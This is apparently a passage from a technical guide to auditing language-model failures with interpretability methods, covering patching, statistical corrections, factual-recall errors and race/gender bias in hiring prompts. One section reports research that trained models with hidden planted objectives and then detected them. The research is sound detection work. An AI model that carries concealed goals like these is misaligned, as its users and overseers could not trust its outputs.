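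| Would changing it change the decision? | The same patch, counting decisions | Ability to change activations | Low once she has chosen the component | Random components again, plus unrelated prompts | This change reverses this share of decisions on prompts like these |

The last two questions can have different answers. Suppose a patch lowers the "Yes" minus "No" score by 0.3 on every CV. If all the scores lie between 1 and 3, no decision changes. If a quarter of them lie between 0 and 0.3, a quarter of the decisions change from "Yes" to "No".

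A patching result also depends on how the auditor chose her test cases. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the reported effect as an average over a population of intervention tests, so she should state the full set of prompts and components she sampled from and how she sampled them.

### An order of work

The cheap tools are most useful early, when the auditor has many possible explanations:

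1. Measure the failure rate, edit the prompts to see what changes it, and set aside half the cases for later.
2. On the other half, use attention patterns, probes or attribution patching to make a shortlist of components.
3. Write down what should happen if one of them contributes to the failure.
4. Patch or ablate it, along with the controls.
5. Repeat the test on the cases she set aside.

Patching all 1,024 heads on 80 pairs of prompts takes 81,920 runs, while patching a shortlist of 20 takes 1,600. But the screening that produces the shortlist can miss important heads, such as one that attends identically to two candidates' names but carries different information from each. The auditor should therefore also patch perhaps 50 random heads that aren't on the shortlist. If several have large effects, the screening has failed and she needs to patch all 1,024 heads.

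A useful prediction is specific enough that a test could show it to be wrong. She might write that replacing one head's output with the output it produces for the other name will close the hiring gap by at least 0.2 logits on 40 fresh pairs, and that doing the same to most randomly chosen heads will close it by less than 0.05. She should also write down her assumptions. *Position* (2026), which calls on interpretability researchers to disclose theirs, lists three for activation patching: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, the patch doesn't activate dormant circuits, and the metric reflects the property of interest. The first matters only if she claims to have the whole explanation.

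In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes automating a similar sequence. An AI agent would turn an expert's complaint into a hypothesis about the model's internals, locate the error, compare possible edits and check their side effects. The agent would choose its tools case by case, because Barez thinks no single method is best. This is a research agenda, so it doesn't yet show that an agent can carry out these steps.

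### When to skip steps and when to stop

An auditor can skip examining the model's internals if a prompt edit gives her enough information to choose a remedy. For example, if removing the pasted article corrects the birthplace, and the developer can filter out such articles, she hardly needs to know which attention head copied the city. She can skip the screening when a full sweep takes little compute, as with a few short prompts on a small model. She can also patch without training a probe first, but she should still test on fresh cases.

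If the failure disappears on a new sample of prompts, the auditor should stop before looking inside the model. Later, she can stop when two kinds of intervention agree on fresh cases, or when the remaining explanations would all lead to the same repair. If her prediction fails, she can return to the screening, but she needs new cases for the next test. After two or three failed rounds, it seems reasonable to report the behaviour and say that its internal cause is unknown.

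She should also fix the number of pairs in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting an average effect $\delta$ at the 5% significance level, she needs roughly

$$n \approx 7.84\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

pairs, where $s$ is the standard deviation between pairs. If $s$ is 0.60 logits, an effect of 0.30 needs 32 pairs and an effect of 0.15 needs 126.

If she instead tests after each batch and stops at the first significant result, ten equally spaced tests raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. "Anytime-valid" methods give intervals that remain valid however often she tests, but these are usually wider than ordinary intervals. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* applies such methods to causal claims about models.

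### Correcting for many comparisons

Screening tests many components at once, so some will look important by chance. If an autoencoder had 24,576 features and none were related to the failure, about 1,229 would still pass a 5% significance threshold.

The Holm correction guards against this. The auditor calculates a p-value for each feature, the chance of seeing at least as large a difference if no real one exists. She sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$th with

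$$\frac{\alpha}{m-k+1}$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 0.05. She stops at the first p-value above its threshold and keeps only the features before it. This limits the chance of even one false positive to $\alpha$.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. It compares the $k$th p-value with $k\alpha/m$ and keeps everything up to the last one that passes. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results she keeps, though the standard guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence between tests. Here are both corrections for five invented heads:

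| Head | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.021 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, the auditor would keep four heads. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three and Holm keeps two. Benjamini–Hochberg, the more lenient correction, suits a first screen if she is going to patch the heads it keeps. On fresh cases, she corrects only for the tests she runs there, so a single written prediction needs no correction and a shortlist of 20 heads needs a correction with $m = 20$.

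*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the false discovery rate in another way. It compares each feature with a "knockoff", a synthetic copy that has no link of its own to the label, and keeps the feature only if it is sufficiently more informative than its copy. This limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, but the share in any one audit could be higher. The paper's example of reporting that at most 10% of 129 discoveries are false is therefore stronger than the guarantee.

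All these corrections deal with chance, so a feature that tracks a confounder can still pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning experiment in which a dead salmon appeared to show brain activity until the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem, because neural networks often contain several sufficient causes of the same output. It calls an analysis a "dead salmon" if it returns an explanation even when the system contains no relevant mechanism. An auditor can test for this by running her whole procedure on a model with random weights.

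### A feature that predicted failure

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) audited GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. Their 300 prompts varied the names, the place, the sentence template and the object one person gives the other, such as "a drink" or "the keys". The model named the right person in 79.7% of them.

They recorded the feature activations of a sparse autoencoder at layer 8, averaged them over each prompt's last three tokens, and compared the 61 failures with the 239 successes. After a Holm correction, 146 of the 24,576 features differed significantly. The strongest had an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, and its automatic label described cryptographic keys. This suggested that GPT-2 was confusing ordinary keys with encryption keys, and that this disrupted its choice of name.

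The failures were concentrated in prompts about "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts (93.3%) but only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The feature was active on 42 failures and three successes, the same numbers as for the word "keys", so it seems to do little more than detect that word. The feature predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.839, and checking whether the prompt contains "keys" would score 0.84.

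Moghadasi and Ghaderi then ran three controls. When they removed the feature at every token position in the keys prompts, accuracy went from 6.7% to 4.4%. A classifier trained on the raw activations predicted failure as well as one trained on the top 100 features (0.929 against 0.927). When they generated the prompts from five random seeds, the failure rate on keys prompts stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but the "cryptographic keys" feature ranked first for only one seed.

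The change in ranking is less serious than it sounds because the features that ranked first for the other four seeds were all among the original top five, with almost equally strong links to failure, and several of them may respond to the same word. But an auditor who used one seed and reported the top feature would have overstated its importance. The original seed also produced the highest failure rate on keys prompts, where the average over the five seeds was 85.2%.

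When the researchers excluded the keys prompts, only five features passed the Holm correction, and they found no clear explanation for the other 19 failures. The main analysis took about 20 minutes on a laptop, and each control took less than ten.

### What the failed ablation rules out

The drop from 6.7% to 4.4% is a change from three right answers to two. It rules out the simplest explanation, that the failure depends on this one feature at layer 8. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the feature doesn't behave like a "sufficient cause", but removing a feature tests whether it is necessary for the failure. To test sufficiency, an auditor would add the feature to prompts about "the ball" and see whether the model started to fail.

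Despite this result, layer 8 carries the cause of the failure, though not in this feature alone. The prompt generator chose the objects at random, so comparing them works like a randomised experiment and shows that the word "keys" makes the model fail. That effect must pass through the residual stream at layer 8, because the later layers have no other input. If an auditor replaced the whole stream there, from "keys" onwards, with activations from the same prompt about "the ball", the model would give its answer for the ball.

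Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that several features may share the effect, or that earlier layers may already have disrupted the choice of name. Some of the effect could lie in the part of the activation that the autoencoder doesn't capture. To narrow this down, an auditor could patch activations between the "keys" and "ball" prompts one layer and position at a time. If patching at the object's position stops working before layer 8, other positions carry the effect by then.

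She should first read what the model wrote. The scoring counts any first word other than the right name as a failure, so GPT-2 may not have confused the two people. It might have continued "gave the keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the house". In that case she should measure the score for "Mary" minus the score for "the", and the heads that choose between the names may have little to do with the failure.

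### Comparing features across models

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder for one model, so an auditor has to label a new set of features for each model she examines. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, instead train one set on a panel of models. To add a new model, they run it and the panel on the same text and fit a matrix $D$ that approximates the new model's activation $h$ from the panel's feature strengths $z$:

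$$h = Dz + r$$

The matrix shows how strongly the new model represents each feature the researchers have already labelled. The remainder $r$ contains whatever the panel's features miss, and a second autoencoder breaks it into further features. An auditor could use this during screening, for instance to compare how a hiring model and four other models use a gender feature.

Wu and Che tested this on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained versions of Mistral and Qwen to promote an invented dessert, defend Ptolemy's epicycles or advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, the highest-ranked feature in the remainder matched the hidden objective. For Mistral, an ordinary autoencoder's best-matching feature ranked only 12th. Subtracting the six leading directions while the models generated text reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of the test prompts to none, though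 it could also make the answers generic.

Planted objectives may be easier to find than a failure that arises in ordinary training. The panel's features also did not explain 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's, so the remainder contains much besides hidden objectives. More importantly for a bias audit, a bias shared by every model in the panel won't stand out. A "keys" feature could mislead an auditor just as easily in an atlas, and Wu and Che treat the feature labels as hypotheses to be tested on new examples and by intervention.

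### Eight practitioners at work

For the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) observed how eight machine learning practitioners investigate failures. Each had about 30 minutes to examine a model that either summarised or simplified scientific papers. They used a prototype toolkit with 17 metrics and 13 diagnostic methods, including three that estimate how much each input word contributed to an output.

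Seven of the eight began by running the model with default or near-default settings, and five described starting with a small sample before moving to the full dataset. All eight combined several kinds of evidence, such as individual outputs and metrics, before drawing a conclusion. Six compared runs to see whether changing the prompt or settings made a difference.

They had more trouble interpreting the tools. Six needed outside help with unfamiliar metrics or visualisations, and even after learning what a metric measured, they didn't know what to do about a bad score. One participant took word-level scores from SHAP, a standard attribution method, as confirmation that the model wasn't working well, although Beekman treats such scores only as clues. Participants also wanted to rerun single examples and attach notes to them, which the toolkit didn't allow.

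Nobody completed a full cycle of forming, testing and revising a hypothesis. Beekman attributes this to the short sessions, the limits of the prototype and the difficulty of interpreting results. He also designed the toolkit and analysed the interviews himself, and the toolkit had no activation patching, so the study can't show how well practitioners use causal tools. It does suggest that written predictions would help, because an auditor who has already decided what each possible result would mean is less likely to get stuck interpreting the actual one.

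### Without access to activations

An auditor who can only send prompts to a model can still swap names on CVs, delete the pasted article or replace one word at a time. In the GPT-2 audit, she could have found the problem with "the keys" by calculating the failure rate for each object. For bias, Beekman's toolkit includes HolisticBias, a collection of sentence templates that vary terms for religion, nationality, disability and other identities.

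SHAP can also work from outputs alone. It approximates Shapley values, which divide a change in score among the parts of the input. Suppose a CV with a neutral name and college has a "Yes" minus "No" score of 1.0. The candidate's real name alone lowers it to 0.8, the real college alone to 0.6, and both together to 0.5. The name lowers the score by 0.2 if the auditor adds it first and by 0.1 if she adds it second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.15. The college's is −0.35, and the two add up to the total change of −0.5. If the model's provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the auditor can ask the same question repeatedly to estimate how often the model answers "Yes".

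These tests can't show whether a model that treats two groups alike represents the difference between them, or whether late layers suppressed a correct answer. She could study an open model that makes the same error, but the two models may make it for different reasons, so her findings would only be hypotheses about the closed one. A better option is to ask the developer to run the internal tests. She would specify the components, the prediction and the controls in advance, and hold back the final set of prompts until the developer has committed to the procedure.

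## Why did the model state a wrong fact?

Most research on how language models recall facts has used questions the models answer correctly. It still helps auditors investigate errors, because it identifies which parts of the network to compare when a model gets one person's birthplace right and another's wrong.

### How a model recalls a fact it gets right

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing of facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They tested GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle". They added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored one activation at a time to its original value.

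Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the name, in layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about the subject. Zhang and Nanda later found that the peak almost disappeared when they replaced words instead of adding noise. Hase and colleagues found that tracing didn't predict where edits worked best.

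Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the fact reaches the output. They took about 1,200 correct answers each from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and blocked the last token's attention to other parts of the prompt. Their results suggest three steps:

1. Early MLP layers add information about the subject at the last token of its name. For "Iron Man", a logit lens there shows words such as "Marvel" and "Stark".
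2. The words that state the relation, such as "was born in", pass information to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in later layers use that information to pick out the matching fact from the name.

Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35–45%, and the critical layers were earlier. Geva and colleagues observed the third step in about 70% of predictions.

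Not all newer models follow this pattern. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models, but finds that attention matters more than MLPs in models based on Qwen. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for a minimal set of layers that must process the name before the model can answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 facts each, using activations from someone else's name at the layers they skipped.

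Several layers were usually necessary, and they were not consecutive for 33% of facts in Llama and 79% in Qwen. When Hochman and colleagues continued the search into deeper layers, they found a second set that also produced the answer for 80% of facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. They don't know whether the models use this second set without intervention. Either way, an auditor who restores an answer by patching one layer has little reason to say that the fact is stored in that layer.

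### Why the model answers at all

When a model gives the wrong birthplace for an obscure politician, an audit should explain both why it answered instead of declining and why it chose that city. It answered partly because training rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none. In the paper's example, an open model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

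In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (released in October 2024). They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replace the MLP neurons. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows the features that contributed to one output token and the links between them.

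The graphs suggested that the model declines to answer by default. Features common to all conversations with the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. When the user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress that group, and the model answers. An unfamiliar name such as "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate enough of the known-name and known-answer features to suppress the group, so the model declines.

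Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features in the original model:

| Question | Usual response | Change | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Declines | Increase "known answer" features | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Reduce "known answer" features | Sometimes a word such as "Underspecified" |
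| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Increase "unknown name" features | Still doesn't decline |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | A famous paper he didn't write | Reduce "known answer" features | Eventually declines |

Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and his name weakly activated the "known answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues think that this suppressed the default, so the model gave a plausible guess. The intervention supports their account, but reducing the same features also made the model express uncertainty about Jordan's sport, which it normally answers correctly. A strong enough change may therefore make the model express uncertainty whether or not these features caused the original error.

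The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

Ferrando and colleagues had already found similar features in Gemma 2. They called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers and worked for every type of name tested. Increasing the "known" feature could make the model invent facts about a made-up athlete, although it reduced refusals only slightly overall. The increases were also large, around twice the length of the residual stream vector.

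They also found that recognising a name affects how much the model attends to it. Increasing the "unknown" feature at a name made later heads attend less to that name, even for people the model normally recognises. This may partly explain why weak attention to a name predicts errors, but they measured only attention weights, not whether the answers became wrong.

An auditor shouldn't expect to find a feature that marks an answer as made up. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched 32,768 autoencoder features in one small model. One promoted the first word of a refusal, but the features most active on wrong answers tracked topic, phrasing and format. A different autoencoder might find a feature that marks made-up answers.

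### Why that city

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) sorts factual errors by the step of recall that fails. In "enrichment" errors, the early layers add too little information at the subject's name. The subject tends to be only weakly associated with any answer, right or wrong, and the model is less certain. In "extraction" errors, the later layers pick the wrong fact. The subject is often much more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one, and small changes to the input are more likely to change the output. The associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied may be extraction errors.

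A model that gets an obscure fact wrong may still have stored it. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, but without extra reasoning it could recall only 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored rare ones.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for right answers inside models that were giving wrong ones. Their main tests used 500 questions on subjects such as birthplaces and authors, and eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a right answer as readable if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than up to eight other answers to the same type of question. With the logit lens, the right answer was readable in 23–42% of failures,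 depending on the model. With a trained probe, it was readable in 27–31%, compared with 10–15% for a control probe trained on random labels.

They then edited the final activation to give the right token as much support as it typically has in successful answers. The right token became the top choice in 83–92% of failures, while random edits of the same size almost never had this effect. Because the edit uses the right answer, it shows that more support would have been enough but doesn't explain why the support was missing. Failures with a readable answer were no easier to fix than the others.

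Another of their experiments is closer to an audit. They found 18 to 45 cases per model in which the model answered a question correctly in one prompt format but not in another. They then copied activations at the last token from the successful prompt into the failing one. Replacing components in the middle layers restored the correct first token in 39–74% of cases. In those models, at least some of the difference between success and failure was present before the final layers.

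The results also count against the explanation that the model says "Milan" because it is the more common word. In 67–82% of failures, the model's average final activation favoured the wrong token, and this preference was correlated with word frequency. But removing the direction associated with frequency fixed only 2–5% of failures.

### An illustrative audit

This audit and its numbers are invented. A newspaper uses an open model with 32 layers to write captions. The prompt contains a news item, "Conti opened his campaign in Milan", followed by "Conti was born in". The model continues with "Milan", but Conti was born in Turin. For comparison, the auditor chooses Ferri, a politician from Bologna who is mentioned online about as often and whose name has the same number of tokens. When Ferri's name replaces Conti's in the prompt, the model correctly continues with "Bologna".

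The auditor first checks that the model has really named the wrong city, since this can save a lot of work. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and appeared to get wrong afterwards. In 77% of them, the problem was the format or length of the answer, and adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the cases.

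Next she edits the prompt and records the Turin-minus-Milan logit difference:

| Prompt | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.0 | Milan |
| "Milan" in the news item changed to "Naples" | −1.2 | Milan |
| Unrelated news item of the same length | −1.1 | Milan |
| No news item | −1.0 | Milan |
| No news item, ending in "Conti's native city is" | 1.5 | Turin |

The news item makes the error stronger, but the error occurs without it. The model's answer to the last prompt suggests that it has stored the birthplace, unless the words "native city" make it guess Turin for everyone. She tries that wording with 200 invented surnames, and the model answers "Turin" for only four.

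Before she looks inside the model, she writes down what each explanation predicts:

| Tool | Never stored | Stored but not retrieved | Overridden by the news item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from the last token to the name | Weaker than for Ferri | Weaker than in a wording that works | Some heads attend to "Milan" in the item instead |
| Probe for city of birth, at the name | No sign of Turin | Turin ranks high | Turin ranks high |
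| Heads with high induction scores | No role | No role | They copy "Milan" from the item |
| Patching | No working prompt about Conti to patch from | Heads that read the name restore "Turin" when patched from the working wording | Heads that read the item restore "Turin" when patched from a run without it |

Weak attention to the name fits either of the first two explanations. If a probe finds no sign of Turin at the name, the model may still have stored the fact and failed to load it.

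**Attention.** She has identified five heads that carry birthplaces for people the model gets right. Without the news item, these heads put an average attention weight of 0.35 on Ferri's name and 0.20 on Conti's. With the wording "Conti's native city is", the weight on Conti's name rises to 0.33. This fits failed retrieval, but the extra attention could be a side effect of the wording.

**Probe.** She trains a probe to choose among 20 cities, using people whose birthplaces the model gets right. The probe is correct for 58% of unseen people, compared with 7% when she shuffles the labels. For Conti, it ranks Milan first and Turin second. A random ranking would put Turin in the top two a tenth of the time, so this ranking alone is weak evidence.

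One head with an induction score of 0.7 attends to "Milan" in the news item, and its direct effect on the logit difference is −0.7. That could account for most of the drop from −1.0 to −2.0 that the item causes, but it doesn't explain why the model still answers "Milan" without the item.

**Patching.** "Conti was born in" and "Conti's native city is" both begin with the name, so the activations there are identical in the two runs, and whatever makes one fail must happen after it. She copies the five heads' outputs at the last token from the working prompt into the failing one. The logit difference rises from −1.0 to 1.0, so the restoration score is

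$$\frac{1.0 - (-1.0)}{1.5 - (-1.0)} = 0.8$$

Groups of five random heads from the same layers score 0.04 on average. When she takes the five outputs from "Ferri's native city is" instead, the model answers "Bologna", so the heads carry information about the particular person. Patching from the failing prompt into the working one lowers the logit difference from 1.5 to −0.3, a score of 0.72.

She concludes that the model has stored enough about Conti to produce "Turin", and that the five heads are part of the reason it doesn't do so after "was born in". The news item makes the error worse. She hasn't ruled out that other components contribute, or explained why this wording fails.

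The evidence would have suggested an override if removing the news item had produced "Turin" and patching the copying head had done the same with the item in place. Missing knowledge would have been the most likely explanation if no wording had produced "Turin" more often for Conti than for invented names and the probe had found no sign of "Turin" either. Missing knowledge would have been harder to prove, though, because another wording might still have produced "Turin".

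She then tests the model on 40 other politicians whose birthplaces it gets wrong without any news item. With the "native city" wording, the model gives the right city for 12 of them (30%, with a 95% interval of 18–45%), and patching the five heads restores the right city for 9 of those 12. For the other 28, she can't tell whether the model lacks the fact or would give it with a different prompt. Her finding for Conti therefore explains only some of the newspaper's wrong birthplaces.

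If the newspaper would rather have no caption than a wrong one, she also needs to know why the model didn't decline to answer. If someone has trained an autoencoder for this model, she could compare how strongly an "unknown name" feature activates on "Conti" and on the invented surnames.

### Choosing a remedy

If the model never stored the fact, the newspaper can supply it in the prompt or have the model decline to answer. Extra reasoning is unlikely to help much. Calderon and colleagues found that models optimised for reasoning could work out only about 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored, a much smaller share than they recovered of the facts they had. Increasing an "unknown name" feature would make the model decline more often, but when Ferrando and colleagues did this, a model refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player.

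Reasoning is a better option for failed retrieval, and it seems to help most with obscure facts. In Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20 points for facts from the least viewed pages and by 11 for those from the most viewed. Reasoning takes more computing time, while changing the question to "native city" doesn't. But the new wording could make the model get questions wrong that it now gets right, so the auditor has to test it on those too. The first-token cue of Sok and colleagues isn't a practical remedy, because whoever gives the model the first token must already know the answer.

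Changing activations while the model runs is riskier. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu et al., 2026) tested four such methods on a model that often failed to report hazards, even though probes could detect them almost perfectly from its activations. At high strength, one method corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but disrupted 4 of 65 correct detections. The task was different, but the result suggests that information a probe can detect may still be hard to bring into the model's answer.

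When the prompt overrides a stored fact, the obvious remedy is to correct or filter the source. Switching models might also help. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compared five pairs of models trained on the same text. In each pair, one model used attention and the other used Mamba, a different way of combining information from earlier tokens. Across 111 facts, which of the two a model used strongly affected whether a false statement in the prompt led to a wrong answer. For Conti, however, the model would still answer "Milan" if the news item were filtered out.

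The newspaper could skip the diagnosis by adding each politician's official biography to the prompt. This should help whether the model lacks a fact or fails to retrieve it, as long as the model follows the biography when it conflicts with a strong association. The auditor can check that by testing the model on the 40 politicians again.

### Long answers and long reasoning

This audit depends on a single token where the right and wrong answers diverge, so a biography with ten false claims may need ten separate audits. Even for short answers, fixing that token may not be enough. When Ruscio and Thompson applied their edit while the models were generating answers, it produced the right first token in 83–93% of failures but the whole right answer in only 31–38%.

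Errors in extended reasoning are even harder to explain. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that counts the letter "r" in "strawberry" by listing the letters and keeping a running total. The final answer is right when the working is short. As the working gets longer, the total in the text stays correct, but the final answer rises to 6 and then to 8. The model has the right number in its prompt and reports a different one, so tests for missing knowledge or failed recall would not detect the error.

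A model can also have learned the relevant facts separately and still fail to use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) presents test cases in which models take a shortcut instead. An auditor who finds such a case has to locate the step where the reasoning goes wrong before she can build a contrast pair. If the model samples its reasoning at random, the error may appear at a different step each time, or not at all. She can keep the text fixed up to one faulty step and study the next token, but then her result applies only to that piece of reasoning.

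## Does the model's decision depend on race or gender?

When swapping names on a CV changes the decision, the auditor still has to find which parts of the model carry the name's effect. Causal mediation analysis splits that effect into the part that passes through a chosen component and the part that goes around it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender and occupations.

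### Total, direct and indirect effects

One of their prompts was "The nurse said that". In their worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%. They measure bias by the ratio

$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}$$

which is about 0.14 here. When "man" replaces "nurse", the ratio rises to 13.1. They define three effects, each of which compares an altered run with the original one:

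| Effect | Word in the prompt | Chosen component's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Total | man | From the "man" run |
| Direct | man | From the "nurse" run |
| Indirect | nurse | From the "man" run |

Each effect is the new ratio divided by the original ratio, minus one. The total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. An ordinary activation patch measures the indirect effect.

A total effect of 93 overstates the stereotype. If a model gave "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse", the ratio of "he" to "she" would start at 1, and "man" could still raise it to 13.1, for a total effect of about 12. Some components with large indirect effects may therefore carry only the information that "man" takes the pronoun "he".

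To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues compared the probabilities of "was screaming" and "was caring" after "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", then changed "she" to "he" and compared them again. This is a fairer comparison because a model without gender stereotypes about these jobs should have little reason to change its preference.

They tested five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and ran some of the tests on five other models. On the nurse-and-farmer prompts, the total effect was 0.12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 1.05 in the largest. In GPT-2 small, patching ten attention heads had as large an effect as patching all 144, and the first six of the ten were in layers 4 and 5. On the occupation prompts, patching 4% of the neurons had the same effect as patching all of them.

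The other 134 heads may still be active. Many of them reduced the effect, so ten heads could match the total while the rest partly cancelled each other out. In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0, while patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3.

### Realistic hiring prompts

The study by Karvonen and Marks is closer to a real hiring audit. They varied the names on 111 IT workers' CVs to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring. With a simple prompt, four open models had race gaps below 2%.

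They then added a company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6–9% when they answered only "Yes" or "No". Asking for written reasoning first removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet took its place.)

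All these gaps favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused them, but deleting it made little difference.

Acceptance rates may explain part of the change. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one. When a model accepts almost everyone, acceptance rates can't differ much between groups, even if a name shifts the model's "Yes" minus "No" score. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma-3 27B still accepted 83% with the realistic prompt. An auditor can distinguish this ceiling effect from a change in the name's influence by comparing the gap in scores, which has no such limit.

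To test subtler cues, Karvonen and Marks replaced the identifying details with membership of a college's alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White and in the same cities. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Differences in prestige could contribute to this, although the researchers chose colleges of broadly similar standing.

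A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning. The researchers also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity. In one pair with the same CV, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her government IT experience was transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker" partly because his experience was mostly in government.

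### Moving race and gender to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then changed the activations with affine concept editing, which moves everyone to the same point along a direction that represents race or gender. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, such as credit decisions. For each layer, they averaged the activations for two groups, giving $r_+$ and $r_-$. They divided the difference between these averages, entry by entry, by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations:

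$$\tilde d = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde d}{\lVert \tilde d \rVert}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $u$ is the same direction with length 1. The target is the midpoint between the two groups along $u$:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u)$$

While the model reads a CV, the edit replaces each activation $v$ with

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

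With invented values $r_+ = (4, 3)$, $r_- = (1, 1)$ and $\sigma = (1, 0.5)$, the scaled difference is (3, 4) and $u$ is (0.6, 0.8). The two averages lie at 4.8 and 1.4 along $u$, so the midpoint is 3.1. Moving an activation of (4, 3) along $u$ to the midpoint gives (2.98, 1.64).

The researchers made this change for both race and gender, at every token and in every layer. In earlier trials, they set the projection to zero instead, which left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint is less disruptive because it is closer to the values a model normally computes.

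The edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1%, and always to below 2.5%, including those based on college names. To measure the cost, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates each model accepted:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before, realistic prompt | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
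| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

With the simple prompt, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes under the realistic prompt mainly to correcting bias, but this seems doubtful for Gemma-3 12B. With race and gender gaps of at most 12% each, raising every group to the most favoured group's rate would add only about 12 points to the average. The model's average acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably also made it more lenient in general.

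### Why it matters where the directions came from

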